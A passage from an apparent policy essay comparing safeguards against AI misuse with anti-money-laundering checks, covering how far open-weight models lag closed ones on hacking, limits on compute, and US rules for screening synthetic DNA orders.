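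The gap in hacking ability may be slightly larger. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at hacking in October, matched what closed models could do six to seven months earlier. Semafor reported in August that the UK's AI Security Institute had estimated the gap at four to seven months. Public tests may also understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of eight to ten months on tests with private questions, compared with four to six months on public ones.

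An identity check on a closed model may therefore keep a new ability from anonymous users for three to ten months. This delay can help against hackers. If a bank's security team gets the stronger model first, it can look for flaws and repair them before criminals have anything as good. A delay of half a year is much less useful against a biological weapon, since vaccines and hospital preparations usually take longer.

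The gap could change. Kimi's developer, Moonshot, is one of the companies Anthropic accused of distilling Claude, so better checks against distillation might also slow the development of open-weight models. A government could also restrict their release, but Mozilla says the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

Launderers have alternatives to licensed firms too, such as couriers and unlicensed money brokers. But they have to pay these people for every transfer, and any of them might steal the money or talk to the police. Someone who downloads a model can keep using it without dealing with anyone again.

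Some attackers already seem interested in running AI models on their own computers. Genians, a South Korean security company, found several signs that the North Korean hacking group Kimsuky had used or experimented with various AI tools, including locally run models. Kimsuky may still use commercial models, which are easier to use and usually better.

### Privately owned chips

Owning the chips avoids a cloud provider's check, but it is practical for fewer people. Egan and Heim noted that the computing used to train leading models had grown 55-million-fold since 2010, making it impractical for most developers to build their own data centres. A criminal who wants to train a leading model has nowhere to put 20,000 chips, but a large Chinese technology company has the space and can collect them gradually. Egan and Heim warned that a few exported chips matter little by themselves, but that a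 buyer could combine many small purchases into a powerful cluster.

Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, so checks on compute are a reasonable obstacle to building a new dangerous model but do little to stop people from using a model that is already public.

### Customer checks by DNA companies

A person who gets advice from a downloaded model still has to obtain the virus or toxin. One way is to order its DNA from a company that makes genetic sequences for laboratories. These companies can compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms, and check who wants it and why. They might send an established polio laboratory a sequence that they would refuse to send to an unknown buyer at a private address.

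Screening DNA orders is a closer precedent for biological misuse of AI than customer checks at a remittance shop. The sale comes before any crime, a single mistake could be catastrophic, and most people who order something alarming are honest scientists. But DNA companies have an advantage over AI developers because they sell a physical product, which they can hold back while they ask questions about a doubtful order.

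The practice of screening synthetic DNA orders is more than 20 years old. Scientists built a poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, and private organisations responded by developing screening software that companies could use voluntarily (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). In April 2024, the White House told researchers with federal life-science funding to buy only from companies that screened. A May 2025 executive order then required agencies to revise or replace those rules, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

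The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, approved suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA. They must also verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years, three years longer than remittance firms must. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, suppliers can no longer mainly vouch for their own compliance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will set standards for the screening systems and verify that they work.

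The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA inside a laboratory. New machines must block any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorised. Open-weight models lack roughly this kind of control, since nobody can make a downloaded model require authorisation.

An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years. But the policy applies only to recipients of federal money, so a private company or individual without it can still buy from a supplier that does no screening.

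Biosecurity researchers have found other weaknesses. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned that an attacker could buy short pieces of DNA from several suppliers and join them together (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). This is the equivalent of structuring cash transactions. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy doesn't cover the many synthesisers already in use, and that people can modify an organism without ordering its DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the change from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do the work.

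Supporters of screening have set clearer goals than governments usually set for anti-money-laundering rules. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Because an attacker needs only one careless supplier, they also want to avoid revealing which companies might let an order through, whereas the thresholds in financial rules are public.

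The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed the June 2026 open letter supporting compulsory DNA screening, according to FAI (2026), a think tank that helped organise the letter. Their support makes sense because screening DNA orders could catch someone their own safeguards missed. Screening would also put the cost of checking on a different industry, though leaders of DNA manufacturers signed too.

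A law could extend the duty beyond federally funded research. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar have proposed compulsory screening for every company that sells synthetic DNA to American customers, with audits and tests by people posing as attackers, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that such rules could spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell in the United States. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own measures. In November 2026, NTI was urging Congress to combine two bipartisan bills and pass the result early in the session that begins in January 2027.
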